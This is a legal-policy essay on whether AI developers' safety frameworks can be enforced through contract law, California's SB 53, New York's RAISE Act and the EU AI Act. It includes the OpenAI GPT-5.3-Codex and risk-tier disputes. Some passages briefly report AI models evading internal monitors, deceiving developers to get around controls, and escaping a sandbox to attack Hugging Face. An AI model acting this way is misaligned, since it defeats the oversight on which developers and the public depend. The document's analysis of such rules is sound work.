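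Guz also argued that Bechtel had breached the covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a duty implied in every contract, by ignoring its own policies. The court replied that the covenant protects the terms the parties actually agreed to and cannot add to them. If a policy is a contract term, breaking it is already a breach of contract, and if it isn't, an employer can depart from it "peremptorily, arbitrarily, or inconsistently". An employee who argues only that the company was unfair to ignore its safety framework would lose for the same reason.

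The second case was about cancelling a policy. In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell told its managers that it would find them other posts if their jobs disappeared. It promised to keep this policy as long as no change materially affected its business plan. In October 1991 it announced that the policy would end the following April. Sixty former managers sued, and the claims of eight who had not signed away their rights reached the state's highest court.

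In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court treated the company's job-security policy for managers as a unilateral contract, in which only one side makes a promise and the other accepts by acting. The managers accepted by continuing to work, which also served as their consideration. But the court ruled by four votes to three that the company could end it alone if it had kept the policy in place for a reasonable time, gave reasonable notice and left vested benefits such as pensions untouched. Managers who stayed on after the change accepted the new terms by continuing to work.

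The managers objected that a promise one side can cancel is not a real promise. The majority answered that Pacific Bell had to obey the policy for as long as it remained in force, so the promise was worth something. The dissenting judges thought this reasoning made the promise "only as good as the employer's desire to keep the promise". They pointed out that Pacific Bell had told its managers the condition was not meant as an "easy out", and that it did not claim in court to have met the condition. The majority avoided this objection by finding the condition too vague to measure and treating the policy as having no fixed duration.

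Courts in some other states agree with the dissenters. In a case that *Asmus* discusses, Arizona's highest court held that once a handbook term has become contractual, an employer needs employees' agreement to change it, and that continuing to work does not by itself count as agreement. The company in that case had laid people off ten days after changing its layoff policy.

Under *Asmus*, AI companies would have considerable but not complete freedom to rewrite a contractual safety framework. The invented company that cut its testing period from two weeks to five days on the morning of a launch would probably fail the reasonable-notice requirement. A real company whose new version took effect on the day it was published might also fail it. The requirement only helps someone who can first show that the framework is a contract.

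### Promises that people relied on

A court can sometimes enforce a promise without a contract. Under promissory estoppel, the person suing must show that the company made a clear promise, that they reasonably relied on it in a way the company should have expected, and that they were worse off as a result. The reliance takes the place of consideration. A judge may limit the award to what the person lost by relying on the promise, rather than the full value of what was promised.

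Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023), a law firm's guide to California employment law, describes a man who moved from California to Tennessee for a job at Morgan Keegan, a brokerage. The brokerage withdrew the job after he visited the office in jeans and a T-shirt. The job was at will, so the brokerage could have dismissed him after he started, but an appeals court allowed his claim because he was entitled to a chance to do the work.

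An AI researcher might argue along the same lines. Suppose a recruiter tells her in writing that the company will keep its pause commitment for at least two years. She turns down a job paying $100,000 more, and the company drops the commitment after three months. She can point to a specific promise and a measurable loss. If she had relied only on the published framework, she would have trouble showing that her reliance was reasonable, because the framework has an amendment clause.

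### Handbook terms in English law

English courts also enforce parts of staff handbooks, but they focus on whether a particular passage is suitable as a contract term. In *Keeley v Fosroc* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that a handbook passage was contractual because it dealt with pay and described employees with two years' service as "entitled" to an enhanced redundancy payment. In an earlier case against the London borough of Wandsworth, the same court treated a code on managing sickness absence as guidance, so the employer could change it.

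English employees depend less on this argument than American employees do. After a qualifying period, a statute protects most of them against unfair dismissal whatever their contract provides, and a tribunal can consider whether the employer followed its own procedures. This protects the employee's job, but it would not help an engineer at Google DeepMind in London stop the release of a model. A rule about testing models seems less likely to be contractual, because it looks more like Wandsworth's guidance than Fosroc's redundancy pay.

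### An engineer sues over a release

Suppose a California developer publishes a safety framework and emails it to all staff. One sentence reads: "We will not release a model above our biology threshold until outside testers have had it for two weeks." The board can amend the framework, and the company's offer letters describe employment as at will. The company releases a model above the threshold after five days of outside testing. An engineer who still works there, on the same salary, asks a court to order the company to withdraw the model.

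The claim is weak on the first element, the offer. The rules that helped Toussaint and Guz were about how their employers would treat them, but this sentence is about how the company will treat a model. A judge would ask whether employees could reasonably have understood it as a promise to them in return for their work. The email to staff helps a little, but journalists and governments received the same text. The engineer would have a much stronger claim if the offer letter contained the sentence and described it as a promise to the employee.

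Acceptance and consideration are the easiest elements to establish. Under *Asmus*, the engineer could satisfy both by continuing to work, even if the engineer would have stayed anyway.

The invented sentence is also unusually definite, since anyone can count the days. But the company decides whether a model is above the threshold, and could say that this one was not. Real frameworks, such as xAI's and OpenAI's, often leave the company too much discretion for a judge to find a breach. A numerical threshold and an outside body to apply it would remove most of the doubt.

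The power to amend the framework is a defence only if the company used it. If, before the release, the board had properly changed the period to five days, with reasonable notice, there would be no breach. But if management simply ignored the rule, the company was still bound by it, just as Pacific Bell had to follow its policy until it ended it. An engineer with a contract therefore has a stronger case against a silent breach than against an open amendment, and would be better protected still if the offer letter fixed which version of the framework applied.

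The final obstacle is proving a loss. Damages for breach of contract are meant to put people where they would have been if the other side had kept its promise. The engineer would have had the same job and pay, so the court might award only a nominal dollar. An order to withdraw the model would be exceptional, because judges usually prefer to award money and would hesitate to let one employee decide what a company sells to millions of customers who are not in court.

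A clause in the offer letter could supply the missing loss by letting the engineer leave with a year's pay, $300,000, if the company released a model in breach of the testing rule. The court would only have to check the dates and order the payment. One such payment would not deter a company with a valuable launch planned, but if 500 engineers had the same clause and all used it, the early release would cost $150 million. In the earlier example about pausing, that sum would be added to the cost of breaking the promise, though the company could still decide that the launch was worth it.

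The engineer would also have a better case if the company had fired them for objecting, despite a policy like Anthropic's that protects people who report breaches. Such a promise is addressed to staff and concerns their jobs, and a lost salary is an obvious loss. The promise is much closer to the one in *Toussaint*, though a disclaimer could still defeat it, and whistleblower laws may give the engineer a more reliable claim.

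### Customers and the public

A business customer starts with an advantage over the engineer because it has signed a contract and paid for something. The usual difficulty is that the safety framework is not in the contract. Standard business terms often include one clause that makes the written agreement the whole agreement, to exclude statements made elsewhere, and another that limits what the supplier must pay.

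A large customer can negotiate around this. A bank might require the developer to guarantee that it complied with a named version of its framework before releasing the model, and to refund the fees if it did not. Naming the version prevents the developer from changing its obligation by revising the framework. If the developer broke the guarantee, the bank could recover its own losses, such as the cost of switching to another supplier, but not damages for harm the model did to other people.

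A member of the public has no contract with the company, because they have given it nothing and received no promise in return. An outsider can occasionally enforce a contract between other people. In California, the outsider must show, among other things, that benefiting them was a motivating purpose of the contract and not just an effect of it. Almost nobody could show that about a bank's software agreement. That would change if the contract expressly gave the public, or a named group such as a hospital's patients, the right to sue.

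Someone injured by the model might instead sue for negligence. The company's failure to follow its own framework could serve as evidence of carelessness, but the claim would rest on the injury, not on a broken promise, and would come too late to affect the model's release.

### Why the company has the stronger hand

If the engineer had been the one to skip the outside testing, the company could have dismissed them immediately. Under at-will employment, it would not have needed to show that the framework was a contract, that its wording was definite or that the breach had harmed it. A disclaimer adds to this imbalance because it stops employees from enforcing the policy as a contract but doesn't stop the company from disciplining them under it.

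An employer can't fire someone for certain reasons, such as their race or their refusal to commit a crime. But these limits don't oblige the company to obey its safety framework. When OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, it said they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this. Employees have no equivalent power to remove an executive who breaks a policy.

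At-will employees are free to resign, but resigning is expensive for those with unvested shares. A threat to resign works best when many employees make it at once.

There is an argument for leaving things this way. Judges who favour the employer's side, including the majority in *Asmus*, stress that businesses must be able to adapt. If every employee could sue over every departure from a safety framework, a company's lawyers would probably advise it to publish a shorter and vaguer one. The Arizona judges answered a similar complaint about handbooks by saying that an employer who does not want to make binding promises need not issue them. That answer is reasonable if the result is an employer that promises nothing about layoffs, but less comforting if it is an AI developer with no published safety policy.

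### OpenAI's exit agreements

An internal policy is much easier to enforce when a company writes it into a signed agreement. OpenAI did this with its expectation that former employees would not criticize the company.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from ever disparaging the company. The agreements also barred them from disclosing the restriction. OpenAI's equity documents allowed it to cancel the vested shares of people who refused to sign a release, and for many employees these shares were worth far more than their salaries. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the company, refused to sign and expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth.

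The restriction on criticism differed sharply from a safety framework. It was definite, the employee personally agreed to it, and the company could impose a severe penalty without going to court. A former employee who publicly complained that OpenAI had broken an unenforceable safety promise would have risked breaking an enforceable promise not to criticize the company.

There were doubts about whether OpenAI could have enforced the terms, since letting people keep property they already own gives them nothing new. But few people would risk most of their savings on that argument. After the report, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Publicity, rather than a court, led the company to drop the terms. It told former employees that it released them from the ban on disparagement, except where both sides had promised not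 to disparage each other.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Usage policies, which set out what customers may do with a model, also gain force from contracts. A developer can write one alone, but business customers agree to follow it when they sign up, and the developer can end their access if they break it. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense showed how far such a term can restrain a powerful customer.

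In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. In early 2026 it insisted that its AI suppliers allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic accepted most military uses but refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department replied that the law, not a supplier, should determine what the military may do. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts its business with military contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same day.

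Anthropic sued in March. Later that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order and the designation. She found that the government had probably violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for its public stance. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, which rested on a different statute, while it considered that case. Neither ruling was about whether anyone had broken the contract or whether Anthropic's restrictions were valid contract terms.

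The contract still made a difference. A company can delete a line from its own policy, but the department needed Anthropic's agreement to delete the two restrictions. The department was free to stop buying from Anthropic, and Lin's ruling did not change that. Anthropic was also free to agree to the deletion, and Americans who might come under surveillance would have had no say.

### Musk v. OpenAI

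Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI raised the question of whether a founder can enforce an organisation's founding statements. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. According to *Musk v. Altman* (2026), the judge's January order, the founding principles included benefiting the public, seeking to make the technology open source and not organising for anyone's private gain. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary and moved its employees and nearly all its intellectual property there.

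Musk first argued that this broke a contract. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (2025) quotes the judge's decision. Both sides agreed that no single document was a contract, and the judge rejected the argument that emails between 2015 and 2019 together formed an express contract. She allowed Musk to argue that the parties' conduct had created an implied contract. But when she later required him to choose between claims, he dropped the implied contract claim and pursued unjust enrichment, the claim that OpenAI had unfairly kept a benefit. The court therefore never decided whether an implied contract existed.

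Musk's other main claim was that his donations had created a charitable trust, so OpenAI had to use the money for a specific charitable purpose. This suited a donor better than a contract claim, because a trust does not require the donor to receive anything in return. When the judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring in March 2025, she called the existence of a trust a "toss-up", as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported. At trial, OpenAI's lawyer argued that the donations came with no conditions, according to Michigan Public (2026).

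In *Musk v. Altman*, the judge let the claim go to trial. She held that a donor could sue to enforce the purpose of a gift, and that there was a real dispute over whether Musk gave on condition that OpenAI remain an open-source non-profit. She also cited private notes by Greg Brockman, another co-founder. In November 2017 he had written that he could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because if they changed course three months later "then it was a lie". A public policy rarely comes with such direct evidence of what its authors were thinking.

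Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. It therefore did not decide what OpenAI had promised. The finding was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk had asked for up to $150 billion to go to OpenAI's non-profit foundation, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the dismantling of the for-profit company. He said he would appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

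The case therefore did not settle whether founding statements are enforceable promises. Musk was also better placed to sue than most people who object to a policy change, because he had given a large sum of money, had corresponded directly with the people in charge and could afford years of litigation.

The dispute over timing matters for safety frameworks too, because companies often change them gradually. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, OpenAI pointed to the creation of the for-profit company in 2019, five years before the suit. Musk said that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until a Microsoft investment in 2023 removed the cap on investors' profits. Someone suing over a safety framework may struggle to show any harm from the first small change, and the deadline may have passed by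 the time the harm is obvious.

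## Laws that hold a company to its own published policy

Contract law gives most people no way to enforce a company's safety framework. The engineer could show no loss, the bank had only the rights it had bargained for, and the public had none. A legislature can close part of this gap by requiring the company to publish a framework and letting an official seek a penalty if the company departs from it. The company still decides most of the framework's content and can usually change it later.

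California's legislators explained in the opening findings of SB 53 why they relied on companies' own rules (AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry practice, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Relying on the companies' rules also meant the state did not have to write thresholds for dangerous abilities into a statute, where they would quickly become outdated.

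### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The act took effect on 1 January 2026.

The law applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Only large frontier developers, whose revenue together with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, need a framework. A start-up that trains such a model with investors' money therefore needs no framework until its revenue passes that threshold, but it must still publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents.

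A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to ten matters. These include its capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies when a model may be dangerous, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its models internally. The statute sets almost no minimum standards for these approaches. For example, a company that wrote "we consult outside testers when we think it useful" would have described its approach to outside assessment.

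The framework required by SB 53 only has to cover catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

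When a large developer deploys a new or "substantially modified" model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. Giving selected customers a preview counts as deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so a company can't easily avoid the report by calling a launch a preview. The company's framework must explain how it decides when a modification is substantial, so the company helps to define its own reporting duty.

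SB 53 requires the company to review its framework at least once a year and to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change. The board of the invented company that promised two weeks of outside testing could therefore cut the period to five days on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and explain the change a month later. On this point SB 53 is weaker than the contract rule in *Asmus*, which required reasonable notice before a change. A reader might learn of the shorter testing period from the transparency report due on Tuesday, but only by comparing it with the old framework. The statute also sets no standard for the justification.

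SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and bars large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that honestly misreads its own framework may therefore escape a penalty for announcing that it complied, but the statute contains no similar exception for failing to comply.

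Under California's SB 53, the penalty for a violation depends on its severity and can't exceed $1 million. Since every company that must publish a safety framework under the law has annual revenue above $500 million, the maximum is less than 0.2% of that revenue. The statute doesn't explain how to count violations, so an official might treat a release without a required test as one violation or several. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Outside testers, customers and injured bystanders can complain to that office but can't sue for it, although separate whistleblower rules give some employees their own rights. SB 53 also doesn't create a power to block a release.

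### New York and the European Union

New York's version, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the final text in March 2026. The act uses California's thresholds and the same language on what a framework must contain, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). As in California, a company that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty.

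The negotiations weakened the Act in some respects. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The final version also omits third-party audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But a new office within New York's financial regulator will have the power to write further reporting and publication requirements, so it may be able to close gaps that companies find in the disclosure rules without waiting for the legislature.

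The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework, follow it and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The public may see less than the regulator. OpenAI, for example, describes its Frontier Governance Framework as a "publicly available summary" of the framework it maintains under the code.

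OpenAI's document also shows how the code affects a company between releases. At least every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the risk report on its most capable models, though it considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. If it finds that it has not followed its framework, it must draw up a plan to correct the failure.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
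|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| **Models covered** | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| **Who needs a framework** | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Providers that sign the code's safety chapter; others must show compliance another way |
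| **Deadline for reporting serious incidents** | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Enforcer** | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new state office | European Commission |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

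For a company with revenue of $20 billion, a 3% fine is $600 million, the same as the cost of the three-month pause in the earlier invented example. A penalty of that size could change a release decision, whereas $1 million almost certainly would not. The Commission can also tell a company to restrict or withdraw a model and fine it for refusing. But a breach of a framework would not automatically bring the maximum fine, and a company that leaves the code can try to meet the AI Act's requirements another way.

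American federal law may displace both state laws. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes an executive order, signed by President Trump in late 2025, that outlines several ways to challenge state AI laws, including action by the Federal Trade Commission. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so opponents need a court or Congress to displace these laws.

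Two proposals in Congress would have replaced state rules with federal ones that were stricter in some ways. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft in June. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the draft would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that combined preemption with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. OpenAI had proposed an alternative in June, which was to write SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill into federal law, according to Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance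 of Frontier AI*. The state laws stand unless Congress passes a law of this kind or a court intervenes.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

SB 53 gives companies a reason to change their rules openly instead of breaking them in secret. In the earlier example, an open amendment cost the company $200 million, while a silent breach cost $90 million on average because the chance of exposure was one in ten. A possible $1 million fine barely changes this comparison. But if the law's reports and complaint channels raised the chance of exposure to one in four, the silent breach would cost about $225 million on average, more than the amendment. A strained reading of the rule, at $50 million, would still be the cheapest choice. One would therefore expect disputes under SB 53 to be about what a framework means, as the first public one was.

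OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution and wrote in its safety report on the model, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached this threshold.

According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, argued that OpenAI did not appear to have put safeguards required by its own framework in place before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework required these safeguards for models with high cyber capability, in case a model deceived its developers, sabotaged safety research or hid what it could do. OpenAI replied that a model needs them only when it has high cyber capability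 "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

The two readings lead to different conclusions only for a model that is High in cybersecurity but not autonomous, which is how OpenAI classified this one. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI breached the framework by not having the safeguards, whatever the autonomy tests showed, while under OpenAI's own reading it complied as long as its judgement about autonomy was right.

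That judgement was open to question. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the opinion of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also assumed, without definitive evidence, that the model had dangerous hacking ability, which triggered some safeguards. It did not assume autonomy, although on its own reading doing so would have triggered the rest.

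OpenAI's reading is sensible enough as policy, because a model that can hack but can't pursue a plan for long has less opportunity to sabotage its developer. But SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework as written, even if a different rule would have been reasonable. OpenAI conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the safety report to clarify what it meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the documents were clear and objected that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. OpenAI could easily have updated it by adding the autonomy condition and publishing a justification within 30 days. Instead, it offered the clarification in the report on a model whose release complied only under that reading, which makes the clarification weaker evidence of what the rule originally meant.

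If officials accept whatever reading a company prefers, its framework will restrain it very little in hard cases. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and reading frameworks the same way would reward clear drafting. SB 53 directs courts to interpret the Act generously in favour of its purposes, but it has no rule for interpreting a company's framework.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute has produced no public ruling. A court decision might have clarified how much freedom every developer has to interpret its own rules.

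### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's second complaint was about the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 as its framework under SB 53. It covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines three risk tiers for every category except harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory.

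In September, Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had not published a tier in any category for its three most recent major releases. These were the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations. If each release counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. If an official counted each release's three missing tiers separately, it would be $9 million.

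OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted particular legal requirements. This is a fairly good answer for cybersecurity, because OpenAI had publicly rated Astra "Critical", which is defined almost identically to Tier 3, so an informed reader could work out the tier. The definitions for biological weapons also match closely.

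According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's answer doesn't work for loss of control because the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess that risk. Knowing Astra's tier would also have been useful to the public. A Tier 1 model deceives people only in narrow situations when strongly prompted, while a Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. OpenAI had disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors, so the public had some of the evidence but not OpenAI's conclusion about the tier.

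The wording of the governance framework helps both sides. OpenAI says it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. But it says without qualification that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. If staff did not do this for Astra, the company departed from its framework. If they did, SB 53 required OpenAI to provide a summary of the results when it deployed the model, and leaving them out could be a separate violation. OpenAI's best defence is probably that its safety reports gave the substance of those results in other terms.

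Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that the Attorney General's office announced an investigation into OpenAI in September and sued the company in November, but under unfair-competition and public-nuisance law. That case centres on the Hugging Face attack, so it may not resolve the question of the missing tiers.

### Separate documents for legal compliance

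In February the Midas Project could treat the Preparedness Framework as the document that SB 53 required OpenAI to follow. If the same dispute arose now, OpenAI could answer that the disputed rule isn't in its legal framework. Critics object that a company can keep its more demanding promises in a voluntary policy and comply with the law using a separate document that carries less legal risk.

Anthropic made this division first. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary document. The website TensorFeed accurately describes the compliance document as one that a company "cannot quietly walk back", though the company can still do so openly. Anthropic's best-known promise, the pause commitment, was in the voluntary policy. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, nearly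 two months after SB 53 took effect, and published its reasons, although the change did not clearly fall under the law's rules on amendments.

OpenAI's legal document is broader than its other one in some respects. It covers harmful manipulation, which the European code addresses but California's definition of catastrophic risk does not. It also gives directors a role in amendments. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", though that wording doesn't clearly give either body a veto.

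The governance framework that OpenAI designated under SB 53 is much less definite than its Preparedness Framework about what happens when a model becomes dangerous. Under the Preparedness Framework, a Critical rating requires safeguards even during development. The governance framework defines its tiers in similar language but doesn't list the safeguards each tier requires. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. It mainly covers models already deployed externally and includes internal use only in some cases. The rule that probably helped slow work on Astra in August 2026 therefore has no clear equivalent in the governance framework.

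Defenders of separate documents reply that a company with only one would follow its lawyers' advice and remove its most ambitious promises. With two, they argue, it can try stricter practices without risking a fine whenever one fails. This is a reasonable defence of having a voluntary policy, but that policy remains about as hard to enforce as it was before SB 53.

SB 53 may still apply to the voluntary policies to some extent. It defines a frontier AI framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General could argue that the Preparedness Framework fits that definition whatever OpenAI calls it. The law also bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claimed to have followed its voluntary policy could face a penalty for the claim. No court is known to have considered either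 argument.

### Vague promises and missing inspections

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own policies can favour those that promise little. Suppose one developer promises two weeks of outside testing and allows only 13 days, while another promises "appropriate" testing and allows one afternoon. The first has broken its policy, but the second has a plausible defence, even though its model is probably less safe. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low floor: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly".

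The governance framework contains a lot of cautious wording. Under it, OpenAI "may solicit" advice from outside experts, and its risk assessments "may take place" throughout a model's life. A company that never sought outside advice would not obviously breach the first provision.

The statute limits how vague a framework can be. The framework must address all ten matters the statute lists, and an official could argue that empty phrases don't describe the company's approach. The new laws may also have encouraged more detail, since the Future of Life Institute noticed fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. But a longer framework can still leave every important decision to the company.

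The lack of routine checks is a more serious weakness. SB 53 doesn't provide for inspections or require audits, and the company writes its own transparency reports. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months, but the public can't obtain these under the state's public records law. The Attorney General therefore must rely heavily on employees, journalists and groups such as the Midas Project to learn of a breach.

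The Midas Project based both of its complaints on comparisons of published documents, which showed that OpenAI had not reported certain safeguards or assigned certain tiers. If OpenAI had published a tier for every model without running the tests behind it, an outsider would have had much less to notice. This kind of enforcement catches omissions more easily than false reports, although false reports would be worse.

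The duty to report incidents fills little of this gap. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that OpenAI did not have to report even the Hugging Face attack. Most of SB 53's categories of reportable incident require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. That category excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED reads the exclusion as covering OpenAI's test. This is debatable because OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the state would have to prove both the deception and the increase in risk.

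Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, defended it to KQED as a "meaningful and impactful" bill that the governor would sign, and said the work wasn't finished. Governor Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier, more demanding bill, SB 1047, the year before. New York's RAISE Act lost its audit requirement before the final version, which suggests that audits are also hard to get through a legislature. The realistic alternative to SB 53 in 2025 may have been no state law, and OpenAI would then have faced no penalty for ignoring either of its frameworks.

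### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company wanted the law to make developers monitor new models during training and evaluation, so that they would notice if a model hacked into a computer system or obtained confidential data. OpenAI also wanted stricter cybersecurity rules throughout development.

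At present, OpenAI's duty to monitor a model in training depends largely on what it chooses to put in its framework, which it can amend. A statutory duty to monitor models in training would be a different kind of law, because it would apply even if a company had promised nothing, and only the legislature could remove it. It would also cover the period before release, when the models that attacked Hugging Face escaped.

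OpenAI had commercial reasons to ask, since it had already introduced much of the monitoring it wanted the law to require and competitors might have had more catching up to do. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that compliance costs could create a "moat" protecting established developers from smaller ones. OpenAI had similarly warned in its 2025 letter to Newsom that early-stage companies often can't absorb compliance costs that large firms can.

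Most start-ups would be exempt from the new duties if California kept the $500 million revenue threshold, and the extra cost would fall mainly on OpenAI's large rivals. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary whatever OpenAI's motives. A monitoring rule that helps OpenAI commercially could still stop the next escaped model, provided someone outside the company can check that the monitoring is running.

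## Liability for misleading the public, investors and charity regulators

A company may be free to ignore its own safety framework and still break the law by claiming to follow it. If no contract or statute holds the invented company to its promise of two weeks of outside testing, it can lawfully release its model after five days. But if it tells customers that the testers had the full two weeks, it has misled them, and a regulator can act on the false claim without showing that anyone had a right to the testing.

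A company can also mislead people without breaching its policy, for example by running every required test and then describing an alarming result as reassuring.

The case is harder when managers secretly drop a rule and say nothing, leaving the policy on the company's website. A regulator can still treat the page as a misleading statement, because it implies that the company means to follow the policy. Managers can avoid this by changing the page before they drop the rule. Deception law, like SB 53, therefore restrains secret breaches much more than open amendments.

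### Consumer law and the Facebook precedent

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, set out the elements of deception in 1983. The company must have said, omitted or done something likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and the point must have been material, meaning likely to affect what they bought or did. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. SB 53 is less strict because it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

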